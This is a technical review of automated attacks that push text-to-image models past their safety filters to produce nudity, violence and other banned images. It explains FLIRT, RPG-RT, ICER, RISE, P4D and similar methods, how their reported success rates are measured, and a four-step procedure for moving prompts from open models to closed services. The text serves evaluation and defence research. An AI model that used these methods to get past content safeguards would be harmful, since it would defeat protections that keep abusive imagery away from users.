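DiffZOO claims in its abstract to beat earlier methods by 8.5 percentage points, but on nudity this is its lead over random substitutes. The printed average for Ring-A-Bell, the strongest earlier method, is 42.67%, although the six figures beside it average 48.67%. Using the recalculated average, DiffZOO leads Ring-A-Bell by about 9.7 points.

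Dang and colleagues also report results for two online services, with 20 prompts per type of content. Random substitutes did better than DiffZOO in three of the four comparisons, though two of the four differences were a single prompt. They tested what they describe as open-source historical versions of the services to avoid refusals and query limits, so the results are weak evidence about the live versions.

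### FLIRT: revising the examples shown to a language model

A language model can write the prompts instead. Given a few examples, it can produce more text of the same kind without retraining, which is called in-context learning. *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses this ability in its loop. The language model receives an instruction and four example prompts, then writes a new prompt. The target model generates an image from it, and Q16 and NudeNet check the image. If either flags the image, the new prompt can replace one of the examples, and later prompts will tend to resemble it.

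Mehrabi and colleagues tried four rules for updating the examples:

- First in, first out: the new prompt replaces the oldest example. The human-written seed prompts soon disappear, and the search can drift away from its original subject.
- Last in, first out: the new prompt replaces only the most recent addition, so most of the seed prompts stay.
- Scoring: the new prompt replaces an example only if this raises the total score of the set.
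- Scoring with last in, first out: the new prompt can replace only the most recent addition, and only if it raises the score. If nothing has changed for a long time, the program makes the replacement anyway.

The score of a set of examples $X$ is a weighted sum:

$$\text{Score}(X)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,O_i(X)$$

Each $O_i$ measures something the tester wants, such as high scores from the judges, varied examples or wording that doesn't look toxic, and $\lambda_i$ sets its importance. Suppose only the French-horn score matters and the four examples have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. A new prompt that scores 0.6 would replace the one at 0.2, raising the total from 1.8 to 2.2. The next prompt would then have to score above 0.4 to enter the set.

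Mehrabi and colleagues compared FLIRT with a baseline that updates its examples only once. The baseline writes 1,000 prompts, picks new examples from them, favoring those the judges scored highly, and then writes 1,000 more. FLIRT ran for 1,000 rounds. The table shows success rates, with the share of distinct prompts in parentheses.

| Target | One update | Scoring | Scoring with last in, first out |
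|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 33.6% (97.8%) | 85.2% (57.1%) | 69.7% (97.3%) |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | 23.9% (98.7%) | 90.8% (30.8%) | 56.3% (95.1%) |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 14.1% (98.0%) | 41.0% (88.8%) | 34.6% (96.8%) |

Repeated updates clearly help, but the method with the highest success rate doesn't always find the most distinct working prompts. Against the Medium setting, scoring succeeded 90.8% of the time by repeating itself, and it found at most about 308 different working prompts in 1,000 rounds. Scoring with last in, first out succeeded only 56.3% of the time but found at least 514, so a developer who wants to fix weaknesses would learn more from it. Adding variety to the score also reduces repetition but lowers the success rate.

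Another objective favors prompts that look harmless by rewarding low toxicity. With a weight of 0.5, it reduced the share of toxic prompts against Stable Diffusion from 82.7% to 6.7% and the success rate from 93.2% to 53.6%.

Because the judges steer the loop, Mehrabi and colleagues tested the effect of judging mistakes by randomly flipping 5%, 10% and 20% of the judges' labels. The scoring rule still succeeded 89.0%, 87.9% and 77.6% of the time. The loop therefore tolerates random mistakes, which tend to cancel out. A detector that always mistakes trombones for French horns is a bigger problem, because the loop is rewarded every time it exploits the mistake.

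### RPG-RT: retraining the prompt writer

FLIRT never changes the language model, so it can store what it learns only in a few examples. RPG-RT, a method by Cao and colleagues, retrains the model instead. They start with Vicuna-7B, an open language model, because models with safety training may refuse the task. In each of ten rounds, the model writes 30 versions of every original prompt, and the target's replies become training data.

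A commercial service doesn't return a score, so RPG-RT works with comparisons. As described earlier, it sorts the replies into refusals, harmless images and violations. It then ranks pairs of versions of the same prompt:

- A version that produces a violation beats one that produces a refusal or a harmless image.
- Between two violations, or two harmless images, the one with the higher score wins.
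- Refusals aren't ranked against each other or against harmless images.

Suppose that 3 of the 30 versions produce a French horn, 12 produce some other picture and 15 get a refusal. Each horn beats all 27 of the other replies, which gives 81 pairs. Adding the 3 pairs of horns and the 66 pairs of other pictures brings the total to 150 usable pairs out of a possible 435. The model then trains on these pairs by direct preference optimization, which makes the better text in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

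#### Scoring the banned content separately

To rank images of the same type, RPG-RT needs a score. Overall CLIP similarity would be a poor choice. A musician with a French horn in a park looks much like the same musician without one, so a picture could score well with no horn in it. Cao and colleagues therefore train a small network to separate the banned content from the rest of the picture. The score is

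$$\text{score}=h+c\cdot m$$

where $h$ is the amount of banned content, $m$ is how well the rest of the picture matches what an ordinary model draws from the original prompt, and $c$ is a weight, normally 2. The network learns $h$ from pairs of images that the loop has already collected, one with the banned content and one without. For each pair, training reduces

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(h_{\text{with}}-h_{\text{without}})}}$$

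which gets smaller as the image with the banned content pulls ahead.

Raising $c$ from 1 to 2 to 3 lowered the attack success rate against Stable Diffusion's image filter from 77.72% to 43.16% to 23.05%, but kept the images closer to the original request. A fair comparison between RPG-RT and another attack therefore needs to account for how much each one lets the image depart from the request.

#### What the retrained model can do

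Cao and colleagues tested RPG-RT on DALL·E 3, which OpenAI has since retired. RPG-RT succeeded on 31.33% of images (94 of 300), compared with 4.67% for SneakyPrompt and less than 1% for Ring-A-Bell and FLIRT. The 300 images came from only ten original prompts, so the rate across a wider range of prompts could be quite different.

The strongest argument for retraining is that the model also worked on prompts it hadn't seen. After training on 95 nudity prompts, it rewrote 94 new ones with no further updates. Its success rate was 37.94% against Stable Diffusion's image filter and 96.77% on Stable Diffusion 3, close to the 43.16% and 97.26% it reached on the training prompts. SneakyPrompt would have needed a new search for each prompt.

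### Other ways to change the loop

*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) relies on in-context learning, as FLIRT does. Its method, ICER, stores every successful or nearly successful rewrite and shows the language model three at a time. Each stored example has two numbers, $\alpha$ for success and $\beta$ for failure, which both start at 1. A success adds 1 to $\alpha$. A near miss with a score of 0.7 adds 0.7 to $\alpha$ and 0.3 to $\beta$. If the picture strays too far from the original request, only $\beta$ goes up.

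ICER chooses its examples by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each example from that example's Beta distribution, whose average is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and uses the three examples with the highest draws. An example with $\alpha=4$ and $\beta=2$ averages 0.67, while a new one averages 0.5. The new example's draw will still be higher a third of the time, so ICER sometimes tries new examples.

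The tests used only prompts that had failed on all six safeguarded models. With five tries per nudity prompt against Erased Stable Diffusion, ICER's memory raised the success rate from 15.24% to 24.25%. After 2,000 rounds, ICER reached 48.71%, while FLIRT's scoring rule reached 34.55%. A version that picked examples from memory at random reached 43.35%, so having the memory mattered more than how ICER chose from it.

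**No language model.** Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *JANUS* that retraining large language models costs too much, and that methods that refine a single prompt usually optimize a stand-in for the real goal, such as similarity to a target concept. JANUS uses two probability distributions over prompts. One centers on the original request and the other on the same request without its sensitive words, such as "a musician with a French horn in a park" and "a musician in a park". The loop learns how to mix them, and its reward depends on whether the prompt passes the filters and produces the banned content. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, JANUS scored 43.15% on a success measure called ASR-8, compared with 25.30% for the best earlier method. The complaint about cost applies less to RPG-RT and ICER than to some other methods, because RPG-RT retrains a fairly small model and ICER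 retrains none.

*ART* drives its loop with written advice instead of scores. It uses two language models, a "guide" that takes images as well as text and a "writer". In each round, the guide suggests how to change the prompt based on the latest prompt and picture, and the writer revises it. Both models were trained beforehand on harmless-looking prompts that led to harmful pictures. The judges score the results only after all 50 rounds, so the loop can't learn to exploit their mistakes, but it also can't build on confirmed successes. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ART's success rate was 56%. Ordinary photo captions "succeeded" 6.27% of the time under the same judges, which is a rough indication of the background rate.

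**A stricter score.** The loop of Komaei Koma and colleagues, discussed earlier, also rewards image quality and a close match with the original prompt.

#### RISE: evolving strategies instead of prompts

SneakyPrompt finds a prompt that works for one request, so the tester has to restart the search for each new picture. Kharlapenko and colleagues designed RISE to improve general strategies instead, which are ways of turning many different requests into prompts. The loop evolves a strategy by keeping what works and trying variations.

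A strategy's score has to measure how well it works across different requests, because a single prompt may succeed through a lucky word or lucky starting noise. If one strategy produces a French horn for 6 of 20 requests and another for 2 of 20, the first is probably better, even if the second produced the most convincing horn. But each comparison takes many queries. RISE's limit of 4,000 calls allows only about 1,300 prompts for each target and type of content, which isn't many to divide among competing strategies.

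RPG-RT also learns something general, but stores it in a language model's weights. In both cases, the result is more dangerous to publish than a list of prompts, because a strategy or a trained model can keep producing new prompts after a company blocks the known ones.

### When every attempt fails

All these loops need some difference between good and bad attempts. A strict target may not provide one. If one prompt in 100 produces a French horn, the chance that 100 independent tries all fail is

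$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

So more than a third of the time, the loop would spend 100 queries without a single success to learn from.

The methods handle this differently. FLIRT updates its examples only after a success, so until then it keeps sampling from the same language model. In SneakyPrompt, refusals push the network away from the strings it has tried but don't show which ones would work. If DiffZOO gets a score of zero on both sides, its slope is zero. ICER gives partial credit for near misses, but it needs an image for that, and a refusal doesn't include one.

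Cao and colleagues describe two cases that could stop RPG-RT's training. If the target returns only harmless images, the scoring network has no violations to train on. They suggest using a separate model to make pairs of images with and without the banned content. If the target refuses everything, there are no pairs to rank, and the tester could add milder prompts that are more likely to get through. Cao and colleagues encountered neither problem in their experiments, even with commercial services.

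A tester can also start with an easier version of the target, but what the loop learns there may not carry over. Kharlapenko and colleagues' attack program, developed under loose filtering, failed completely under strict filtering. The tester would probably need to tighten the filter gradually and continue the search at each level, which is possible on a local model but not on a service with one or two fixed settings.

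If a loop never succeeds, the tester should report it as a failed random search, because the feedback had almost no chance to help. At a true success rate of 1%, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts to bring the chance of seeing no successes below 5%. Real attempts are rarely independent, since rewordings of the same seed prompt tend to fail together, so the number needed is higher. Spreading the attempts across several different seed prompts is usually better than trying hundreds of variations on one.

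## Measuring attack strength on equal terms

P4D-N, a white-box search, succeeded on 50.65% of nudity prompts against Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). RPG-RT, a query-only loop, succeeded on 31.33% of images from DALL·E 3. The two tests have too little in common for these rates to show which attack is stronger.

| | P4D-N | RPG-RT |
|---|---|---|
| Target | ESD, an open model with one concept erased | DALL·E 3, a closed service with several safeguards |
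| Starting prompts | 361, none of which worked unmodified | 10 |
| Images per prompt | 3 | 30 |
| Judge | NudeNet, with a single "unsafe" score | NudeNet, with five kinds of exposed body part |
| What counts as a success | A prompt with at least one flagged image | A flagged image |
| Printed rate | 50.65% of prompts | 31.33% of images |

The P4D and Ring-A-Bell papers both report using NudeNet to judge attacks, but their scoring rules are not quite the same. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues scored P4D-N and their own attack, Ring-A-Bell, under both rules. P4D-N's rate dropped sharply under Ring-A-Bell's rule. Under P4D's rule, Ring-A-Bell led against only three of five safeguards.

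*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and the judge must measure that quantity accurately. The paper's examples are attacks on language models, but both conditions are also hard to meet for image models.

### Images, prompts and repeated tries

Suppose each image has a 5% chance of showing a French horn. If a tester generates three images per prompt and counts the prompt when any of them shows a horn, the success rate is

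$$1-0.95^3\approx 14.3\%$$

With 30 images per prompt it would be 78.5%. The attack is no stronger, only the counting rule has changed.

This calculation assumes that every prompt is equally likely to work. If 5% of prompts always worked and the rest never did, the rate would stay at 5% however many images the tester generated. Real results fall between these extremes, so converting one kind of rate into the other requires the results for each prompt. But a per-prompt rate based on three images is always between one and three times the per-image rate, so P4D-N's 50.65% means that between 16.9% and 50.65% of its images succeeded. Cao and colleagues later ran P4D-N on ESD with other starting prompts and measured a per-image rate of 32.14%, which is well within that range.

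Chouldechova and colleagues found a more extreme case in a published comparison, where the paper's own method had 392 tries per prompt and the competing method had one. With 392 tries, a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. They also sampled 50 answers from a language model for each unmodified harmful prompt, and got at least one success for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 published attacks had reported 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. Image models start from random noise, so the same check makes sense for them. An attack that gets three images per prompt should have to beat the original prompt's success rate with three images.

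The starting prompts also affect measured attack strength, and many studies take theirs from I2P. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) had human annotators relabel the whole set, and they classed 36.3% of the prompts as safe or irrelevant. Another 35.1% concerned copyright, which wasn't one of the original categories. When an attack fails on a harmless prompt, the reason may be that there was no harmful content to elicit.

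### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. If the judge flags a share TPR of real violations and a share FPR of innocent images, the printed rate will on average be

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

A judge might catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 5% of other images. If half of the images are violations, the measured rate is 47.5%, which is close enough to the true rate. If only 1% are violations, the measured rate is 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate. The same judge can therefore be adequate for an unprotected open model, where violations are common, but useless for a strict commercial service, where they are rare.

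A judge's errors also vary between targets and between attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is right 80% of the time on two systems with the same true attack success rate of 50%, yet reports 60% for one and 46% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. They suspect that gibberish prompts cause more false alarms than ordinary ones, which fits the false alarms Chin and colleagues found on images generated from random tokens.

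### The RISE audit

In September 2026, as part of their work on RISE, the loop that evolves strategies, Kharlapenko and colleagues compared several common judges with human annotators. The annotators sorted about 1,300 images from several target models into no or weak violation, borderline, and explicit violation. Only explicit violations counted as successes. Where the team collected repeated labels, three or four people labeled each image.

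Kharlapenko and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity, which is usually described as moderate agreement. For self-injury, violence, suicide and hate it ranged from 0.38 down to 0.24, and they decided to compare attacks on nudity only.

The table shows precision (the share of a judge's flags that people agreed with), then recall (the share of human-confirmed violations that the judge flagged). InternVL2 is an open vision-language model. The Gemini judge is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with written criteria, which the team revised after looking at the judge's mistakes and then froze. It scores each image from 0 to 1 and counts 0.7 or more as a violation.

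| Source of the nudity images | Violations / images | NudeNet | InternVL2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | 137 / 258 | 0.88 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.76 |
| DALL·E 3 | 53 / 189 | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 26 / 164 | 0.60 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.88 | 0.51 / 0.73 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 21 / 64 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.33 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 22 / 87 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.29 / 0.95 | 0.56 / 0.91 |

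On DALL·E 3, NudeNet found about 4 of the 53 violations. InternVL2 found most of them, but about two thirds of its flags were wrong. The paper's introduction gives slightly worse figures for both judges than its tables do. Gemini was the best of the three overall, though on every target except Leonardo.ai, between a third and a half of its flags were wrong.

Gemini's precision drops from 0.87 on Leonardo.ai to 0.51 on Nano Banana Pro because Nano Banana Pro had fewer real violations. Gemini's false positive rate, calculated from the table, is about 13% for both.

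The exact cutoff also matters. On a set of 582 images, moving it from 0.7 to 0.8 raised Gemini's precision from 0.70 to 0.95 but cut its recall from 0.84 to 0.39. Switching to another judge isn't always possible because some models refuse to evaluate this material, as GPT-4.1 did for 242 images.

For violence and other non-sexual content on DALL·E 3, Gemini's precision was only 0.49. Q16, which many earlier studies used for this purpose, had a precision of 0.24.

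These figures shouldn't be applied to every NudeNet result. The team took many of the images from its own attack pipeline and deliberately oversampled those with high Gemini scores. Images that have passed a commercial filter are probably harder for NudeNet to detect than the more explicit ones an open model generates, and NudeNet's recall on Leonardo.ai was much higher.

### What happened to the loops' success rates

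Kharlapenko and colleagues then ran three existing loops, RPG-RT, Curiosity and FGPI, with their usual judges and rescored the results with Gemini. Curiosity is an older method from language-model testing. FGPI, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*, uses a vision-language model to examine each prompt with its image, suggest a change and rewrite the prompt. Xu, Chen and colleagues had reported 85.71% for FGPI on DALL·E 3.

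| Loop | Target | Success by the method's own judge | Success by the Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | FLUX.2 with loose moderation | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| FGPI, rebuilt from its description | FLUX.2 with loose moderation | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 images in 990 calls (0.3%) |

The RPG-RT row switches from counting prompts to counting images partway across. Three images must come from between one and three prompts, so the comparable drop is from 52% of prompts to between 3% and 9%. That is still a large drop, but much smaller than the 170-fold drop you get by comparing the printed numbers directly.

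The FGPI row shows why per-image success rates are hard to convert to per-prompt rates. The loop made five rewrites per prompt, and 2.9% of the images succeeded, or about 11 of 375. If the successes had been spread evenly across prompts, about 14% of prompts would have had at least one. Only 6.7% did, because all the successes came from a few prompts.

RPG-RT's result looks inconsistent with the calibration table. NudeNet missed most violations on DALL·E 3 but was usually right when it flagged an image, yet here it flagged images for 17 prompts while Gemini found only three violating images. This is probably because RPG-RT had trained on NudeNet's verdicts. A loop rewarded by a judge collects images that the judge gets wrong, so the judge's precision on ordinary images is a poor guide to its precision on these. Gemini may also have missed a few violations.

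Training with the Gemini judge instead of the old reward raised per-image success, as judged by Gemini, from 0% to 13.0% for Curiosity, from 2.9% to 8.3% for FGPI and from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT. FGPI's prompt writer scored 2.5% without any training, so training with the old reward had added only 0.4 percentage points.

#### Stricter moderation

Curiosity was the attack program mentioned earlier that worked under loose filtering and failed under strict filtering. Both versions of FGPI also dropped to 0% when Kharlapenko and colleagues lowered the moderation threshold from 0.85 to 0.05 without changing the image model.

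Training at the strict setting didn't help much either, because there were so few violations to learn from. FGPI's data collection produced 51 violations in 1,444 calls under loose moderation but only 3 in 1,550 under strict moderation. Most of those came from the seed prompts themselves. RPG-RT also depended on its seeds, and it had no successes on DALL·E 3 when given simpler ones.

Some drops in success rate come from a change of target rather than a weak judge. Kharlapenko and colleagues reproduced SneakyPrompt's reported 100% on Safe Latent Diffusion, but on DALL·E 3 both its own judge and people scored it at 0%. Two newer rewriting methods also fell from 96% and 92% on open models to 0% on DALL·E 3. This is another reason to name the target when quoting a success rate.

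#### RISE's own results

RISE evolves its strategies, then runs the best five without further changes. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one success in three images.

| Target | Evolution, confirmed by people | Best strategies, Gemini | Best strategies, confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2, default moderation | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |
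| Leonardo.ai | 40.1% | not run | not run |

People rejected between a third and a half of the successes that Gemini had counted in the final phase, and this human check makes the results credible. Gemini is a much better judge than NudeNet, but RISE optimizes against it, so the same problem occurs in a milder form.

RISE's 13.33% is a share of prompts and RPG-RT's 0.3% is a share of calls, so the two aren't directly comparable. On DALL·E 3, Gemini flagged an image for 24.44% of RISE's prompts, which means at least 8.1% of its images. RPG-RT's best rate under the same judge was 1.7%. RISE's rate was therefore at least about five times RPG-RT's, rather than the 44 times you would get by dividing 13.33 by 0.3.

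The headline figure of 13% covers only nudity. Some other categories had higher rates, such as 47.0% for self-injury on Nano Banana 2 and 19.1% for graphic violence on GPT-Image-2. For most of these, Kharlapenko and colleagues multiplied Gemini's rate by its precision on a labeled sample instead of checking every success by hand. Annotators also agreed less about what counted as a success in these categories than they did for nudity.

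#### How far to trust the audit

Kharlapenko and colleagues work at a company, White Circle, and tested rival methods alongside their own. They wrote the criteria and labeled the images themselves, so the people confirming RISE's successes had a stake in the result. The annotators received very little guidance, which makes it less likely that the instructions influenced their labels but may have reduced agreement among them.

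Their versions of the rival loops are best-effort reconstructions. FGPI had no public code. RPG-RT did, but they had to choose their own 33 prompts, and 990 calls covers only one of the method's usual ten rounds. The loop may therefore have had less chance to learn than in Cao and colleagues' experiments. On Safe Latent Diffusion, their copy of RPG-RT reached 75%, close to the reported 77%, which suggests that the code was working.

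Most importantly for comparing the two families, the audit included no gradient method. It gives good reason to doubt the loops' published rates on commercial services, but it can't show that white-box rates are any more reliable.

### Has anyone rescored the white-box attacks?

P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion all reported results from NudeNet, Q16 or similar classifiers, so their results depend on how accurate those classifiers are. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) describes a manual check of a nudity detector on images chosen to be easy. The detector missed exposed body parts and reported ones that weren't there.

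Several studies have since rescored white-box prompts, though mostly on newer models or safeguards. *TEA* reports the largest gap. NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the images that the unerased FLUX.1-dev model generated from MMA-Diffusion's prompts, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained for safety checks, flagged 11.50% of the same images as sexual.

LlavaGuard also makes errors. Jin and colleagues tested a version of it on more than 11,000 human-labeled images of many kinds, where it caught 44.92% of violations and wrongly flagged 4.06% of images without violations. If those error rates applied here, the formula above would give a true rate of about 18%, which is a rough estimate but far below 67.90%.

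*VisualErase* reports a similar result for UnlearnDiffAtk. The attack's success rate against the paper's own defense was 30.5% when measured with NudeNet and zero under a stricter rule. Blurred patches, male torsos, covered people, armor and puppets could all trigger NudeNet. The stricter rule came from 83 labeled images and favors precision, so it will miss some real successes, which always makes a defense look better.

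*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) takes a more careful approach, scoring the same outputs with both a vision-language model and NudeNet. It warns that a disagreement between the two doesn't show which is right, since they may use different severity thresholds. A low NudeNet rate can also come from a model that no longer produces coherent images.

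Human checks sometimes confirm the classifier's results. In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, five annotators judged 2,000 images per method and confirmed that the paper's own erasure training reduces nudity, as the classifier had indicated. This training is designed to hold up under different starting noise. But the annotators judged images from ordinary prompts, and optimized prompts may produce stranger images and more false alarms.

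None of these studies had people relabel the original attacks on ESD, so P4D's 50.65% and UnlearnDiffAtk's 76.05% still depend on NudeNet's labels. The true rates could well be lower, but it is hard to guess by how much, because false alarms make up a smaller share of flagged images for a model that often generates nudity than for a strict service.

Newer papers use different standards. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (2025) uses NudeNet with a cutoff of 0.45, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* raises it to 0.8 to reduce false positives. *EGLOCE* (2026) scores white-box prompts with NudeNet. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses a multimodal language model as its main judge but also reports NudeNet scores for comparison with older work.

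### Tests that run both families together

Cao and colleagues provide the broadest direct comparison. They ran three white-box searches and several query-only methods on 19 protected systems. Every test used the same 95 nudity prompts, 30 images per prompt, and NudeNet as the detector. The table shows the share of images that NudeNet flagged for some of these systems.

| Safeguard | MMA-Diffusion | P4D-K | P4D-N | SneakyPrompt | FLIRT | RPG-RT |
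|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.16% | 29.12% | 32.14% | 8.46% | 13.86% | 62.91% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.95% | 0.98% | 0.67% | 0.74% | 1.93% | 40.35% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 15.72% | 18.07% | 23.93% | 12.53% | 26.14% | 41.15% |
| List of banned words | 19.86% | 28.28% | 11.86% | 29.30% | 34.56% | 80.98% |
| Stable Diffusion's image filter | 14.91% | 14.39% | 14.00% | 14.39% | 14.91% | 43.16% |
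| Text filter, image filter and Safe Latent Diffusion together | 1.33% | 3.78% | 3.56% | 4.78% | 5.67% | 13.89% |

RPG-RT scores highest in every row, but it was trained using NudeNet, the same detector that scored it, whereas P4D's search does not use NudeNet. RPG-RT also learned from ten rounds of 30 attempts per prompt. Given the DALL·E 3 audit, a second judge needs to score the results to establish how much of RPG-RT's lead is real.

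Without RPG-RT, the results are closer to what one would expect from the methods' designs. P4D does better than the remaining loops against ESD, where access to the weights is most useful. SneakyPrompt and FLIRT do better than P4D-N against a list of banned words, which P4D's objective does not account for. Results differ about as much within each family as between the two families.

Cao and colleagues also tested other types of content. For "discrimination", they used a skin-tone classifier and counted faces with darker skin as unsafe. This doesn't measure discrimination, so the rates of 69.44% for RPG-RT and 63.33% for P4D-K against Safe Latent Diffusion are of no use to a developer.

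Jin and colleagues used a stronger judge, GPT-4o, and had people verify its decisions. They ran 400 prompts through a pipeline with a language model checking the text and a classifier checking the image. Across seven image models, human-verified success was 6.25% to 8.25% for SneakyPrompt and 4.00% to 5.00% for MMA-Diffusion. Ring-A-Bell never exceeded 0.50%, probably because the text checker recognized its gibberish. (Jin and colleagues class Ring-A-Bell as white-box, unlike Cao and colleagues, so an average for either family depends on who is sorting.)

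PGJ and DACA, which use language models to rewrite prompts, got past both checkers about half the time. But people confirmed violations for only 1.25% to 8.00% of the prompts, because most of the images that got through were harmless. A method's bypass rate can therefore be several times higher than its success rate.

In this study, human checking never lowered a result by more than half a percentage point, whereas human checking nearly halved RISE's rate on DALL·E 3. GPT-4o may be the better judge, but its task was also easier because none of the attacks had optimized against it.

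SneakyPrompt beats MMA-Diffusion by 5 to 17 prompts out of 400, depending on the image model. This lead is better evidence of its ability to get past a text checker than of its ability to find what a model can still draw. The test left out models with erased concepts, as well as the P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk attacks.

*RT2I-Bench* (Glentis, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks for effectiveness, transfer and stealth. The strongest attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on most of the models tested. This isn't directly comparable with the single-digit rates from Jin and colleagues, because *RT2I-Bench* also counts attacks that make a model draw the wrong thing, such as a trombone instead of a French horn. Such failures are worth knowing about, but they are different from getting past a safeguard. The benchmark's collection of strong prompts contains 1,439 that cause misaligned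 or targeted outputs and 173 that cause toxic ones.

This evidence doesn't show that either family is stronger overall. P4D does better than the simpler loops on ESD. In these tests, only the loops have human-confirmed successes on current commercial services. Settling the question would require running both on the same erased model and the same filtered system, then having people label the images without knowing which attack produced them.

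### Checking a reported rate

- **Denominator.** Find out whether the rate counts prompts, images or calls. Dividing a per-prompt rate by the number of images per prompt gives the lowest per-image rate it could represent.
- **Number of tries.** Some papers count a prompt as successful if any of several settings or attack variants works. These are extra tries, just like extra images.
- **Baseline.** Look for the success rate of the unmodified prompts, and of random changes to them, with the same number of images.
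- **Starting prompts.** Check how many there were, whether they really ask for banned content, and whether the researchers removed those that already worked.
- **Target.** The model's name isn't enough. A usable report gives the version, the date, the moderation level and every filter that was on.
- **Judge.** "NudeNet" could mean different versions, labels and cutoffs. The paper should report precision and recall on images from this target and this attack.
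- **Feedback.** If the search optimized against the judge, a different judge or a person should confirm the successes.
- **Rival methods.** See who ran them, whether they reproduced the published results first, and whether they got the same budget.
- **Type of failure.** Getting past a filter, ignoring the user's request and drawing something forbidden are separate outcomes, and only the last is a violation.

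## Preparing prompts on an open model for a closed service

A tester can also combine the two approaches by searching for prompts on a model whose weights they have, then sending the finished prompts to a service they can only query. The search can use gradients, and the service receives no queries until the search is finished. Success depends on transfer, which is how often prompts that work on one model also work on another.

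For a French horn, the procedure could go like this:

1. Choose an open stand-in for the service. This can be a whole image model with a horn filter around it, or only a surrogate encoder, which is a text encoder that the tester uses in place of the service's own.
2. Search on the stand-in for hard prompts, since the service accepts only text.
3. Try the prompts on several other open models and keep those that work on most of them.
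4. Send the remaining prompts to the service and judge the images.

### When a prompt should carry over

If the service has the same text encoder as the stand-in, its image model receives the same embedding for the same prompt. If the encoders differ but were trained on similar web captions, an odd prompt's embedding may still be close to that of "French horn" in both.

Chin and colleagues measured transfer between four safeguarded open models. The table shows how many of the P4D-N nudity prompts found on one model also worked on another.

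| Found on | Works on ESD | Works on Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | Works on Safe Latent Diffusion, Strong | Works on negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) | – | 94.90% | 96.94% | 62.24% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 17.78% | – | 83.33% | 31.11% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Strong | 19.30% | 71.93% | – | 17.54% |
| Negative prompt | 41.27% | 71.43% | 71.43% | – |

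The negative-prompt system runs on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has a different text encoder and filtered training data. The other three run on version 1.4. Prompts found on ESD did much worse on the 2.0 system than on the two versions of Safe Latent Diffusion, which fits the idea that a shared encoder helps. But fewer than a fifth of the prompts found on Safe Latent Diffusion worked on ESD, even though those systems also share an encoder, so the safeguard matters at least as much as the encoder.

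### What gets in the way

Another encoder may interpret an odd prompt completely differently. Many services also have a language model rewrite the prompt before passing it to the image model, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3. Rewriting can remove the tokens that made an optimized prompt work.

Filters then reduce the success rate further. Suppose a horn prompt has a 50% chance of passing the service's text filter. If it passes, the horn has a 40% chance of surviving the rewrite, the image model then has a 50% chance of drawing it, and the image filter has a 30% chance of letting the picture through. The overall chance is

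$$0.5\times0.4\times0.5\times0.3=0.03$$

A stand-in with no filters or rewriting might have shown a success rate of 50% for the same prompt.

### Early results, 2023 to 2024

**P4D.** By March 2024, Chin and colleagues had used P4D-K to collect "universal" nudity prompts that worked on all four safeguarded models in the table. These prompts succeeded 56.14% of the time on SDXL (a larger model from Stability AI), 30.70% on Midjourney and 8.77% on DALL·E 3. The percentages fit 64, 35 and 10 successes out of 114. DALL·E 3 refused some of the prompts and left the nudity out of most of the images it returned.

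The paper lists SDXL as a closed model, but anyone can download its weights, so only the two lower figures concern closed services. Those figures are for prompts that had already passed four tests, so a typical P4D prompt would probably do worse. P4D-K keeps the original words, so some of these prompts might have worked on Midjourney without optimization, but the results table has no row for the original prompts.

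Hsu and colleagues tried Ring-A-Bell's prompts on four online services in September 2023. The filters on Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and Runway's Gen-2 blocked nearly all of the nudity prompts until the researchers changed the sensitive words. The table shows the average number of tokens they had to change per prompt to get the banned content.

| Service | Tokens adapted, nudity | Tokens adapted, violence |
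|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 36.75 | 5.25 |
| DALL·E 2 | 44.5 | 35.5 |
| Gen-2 | 33.5 | 4.5 |
| SDXL, hosted by Stability AI | 1.33 | 0 |

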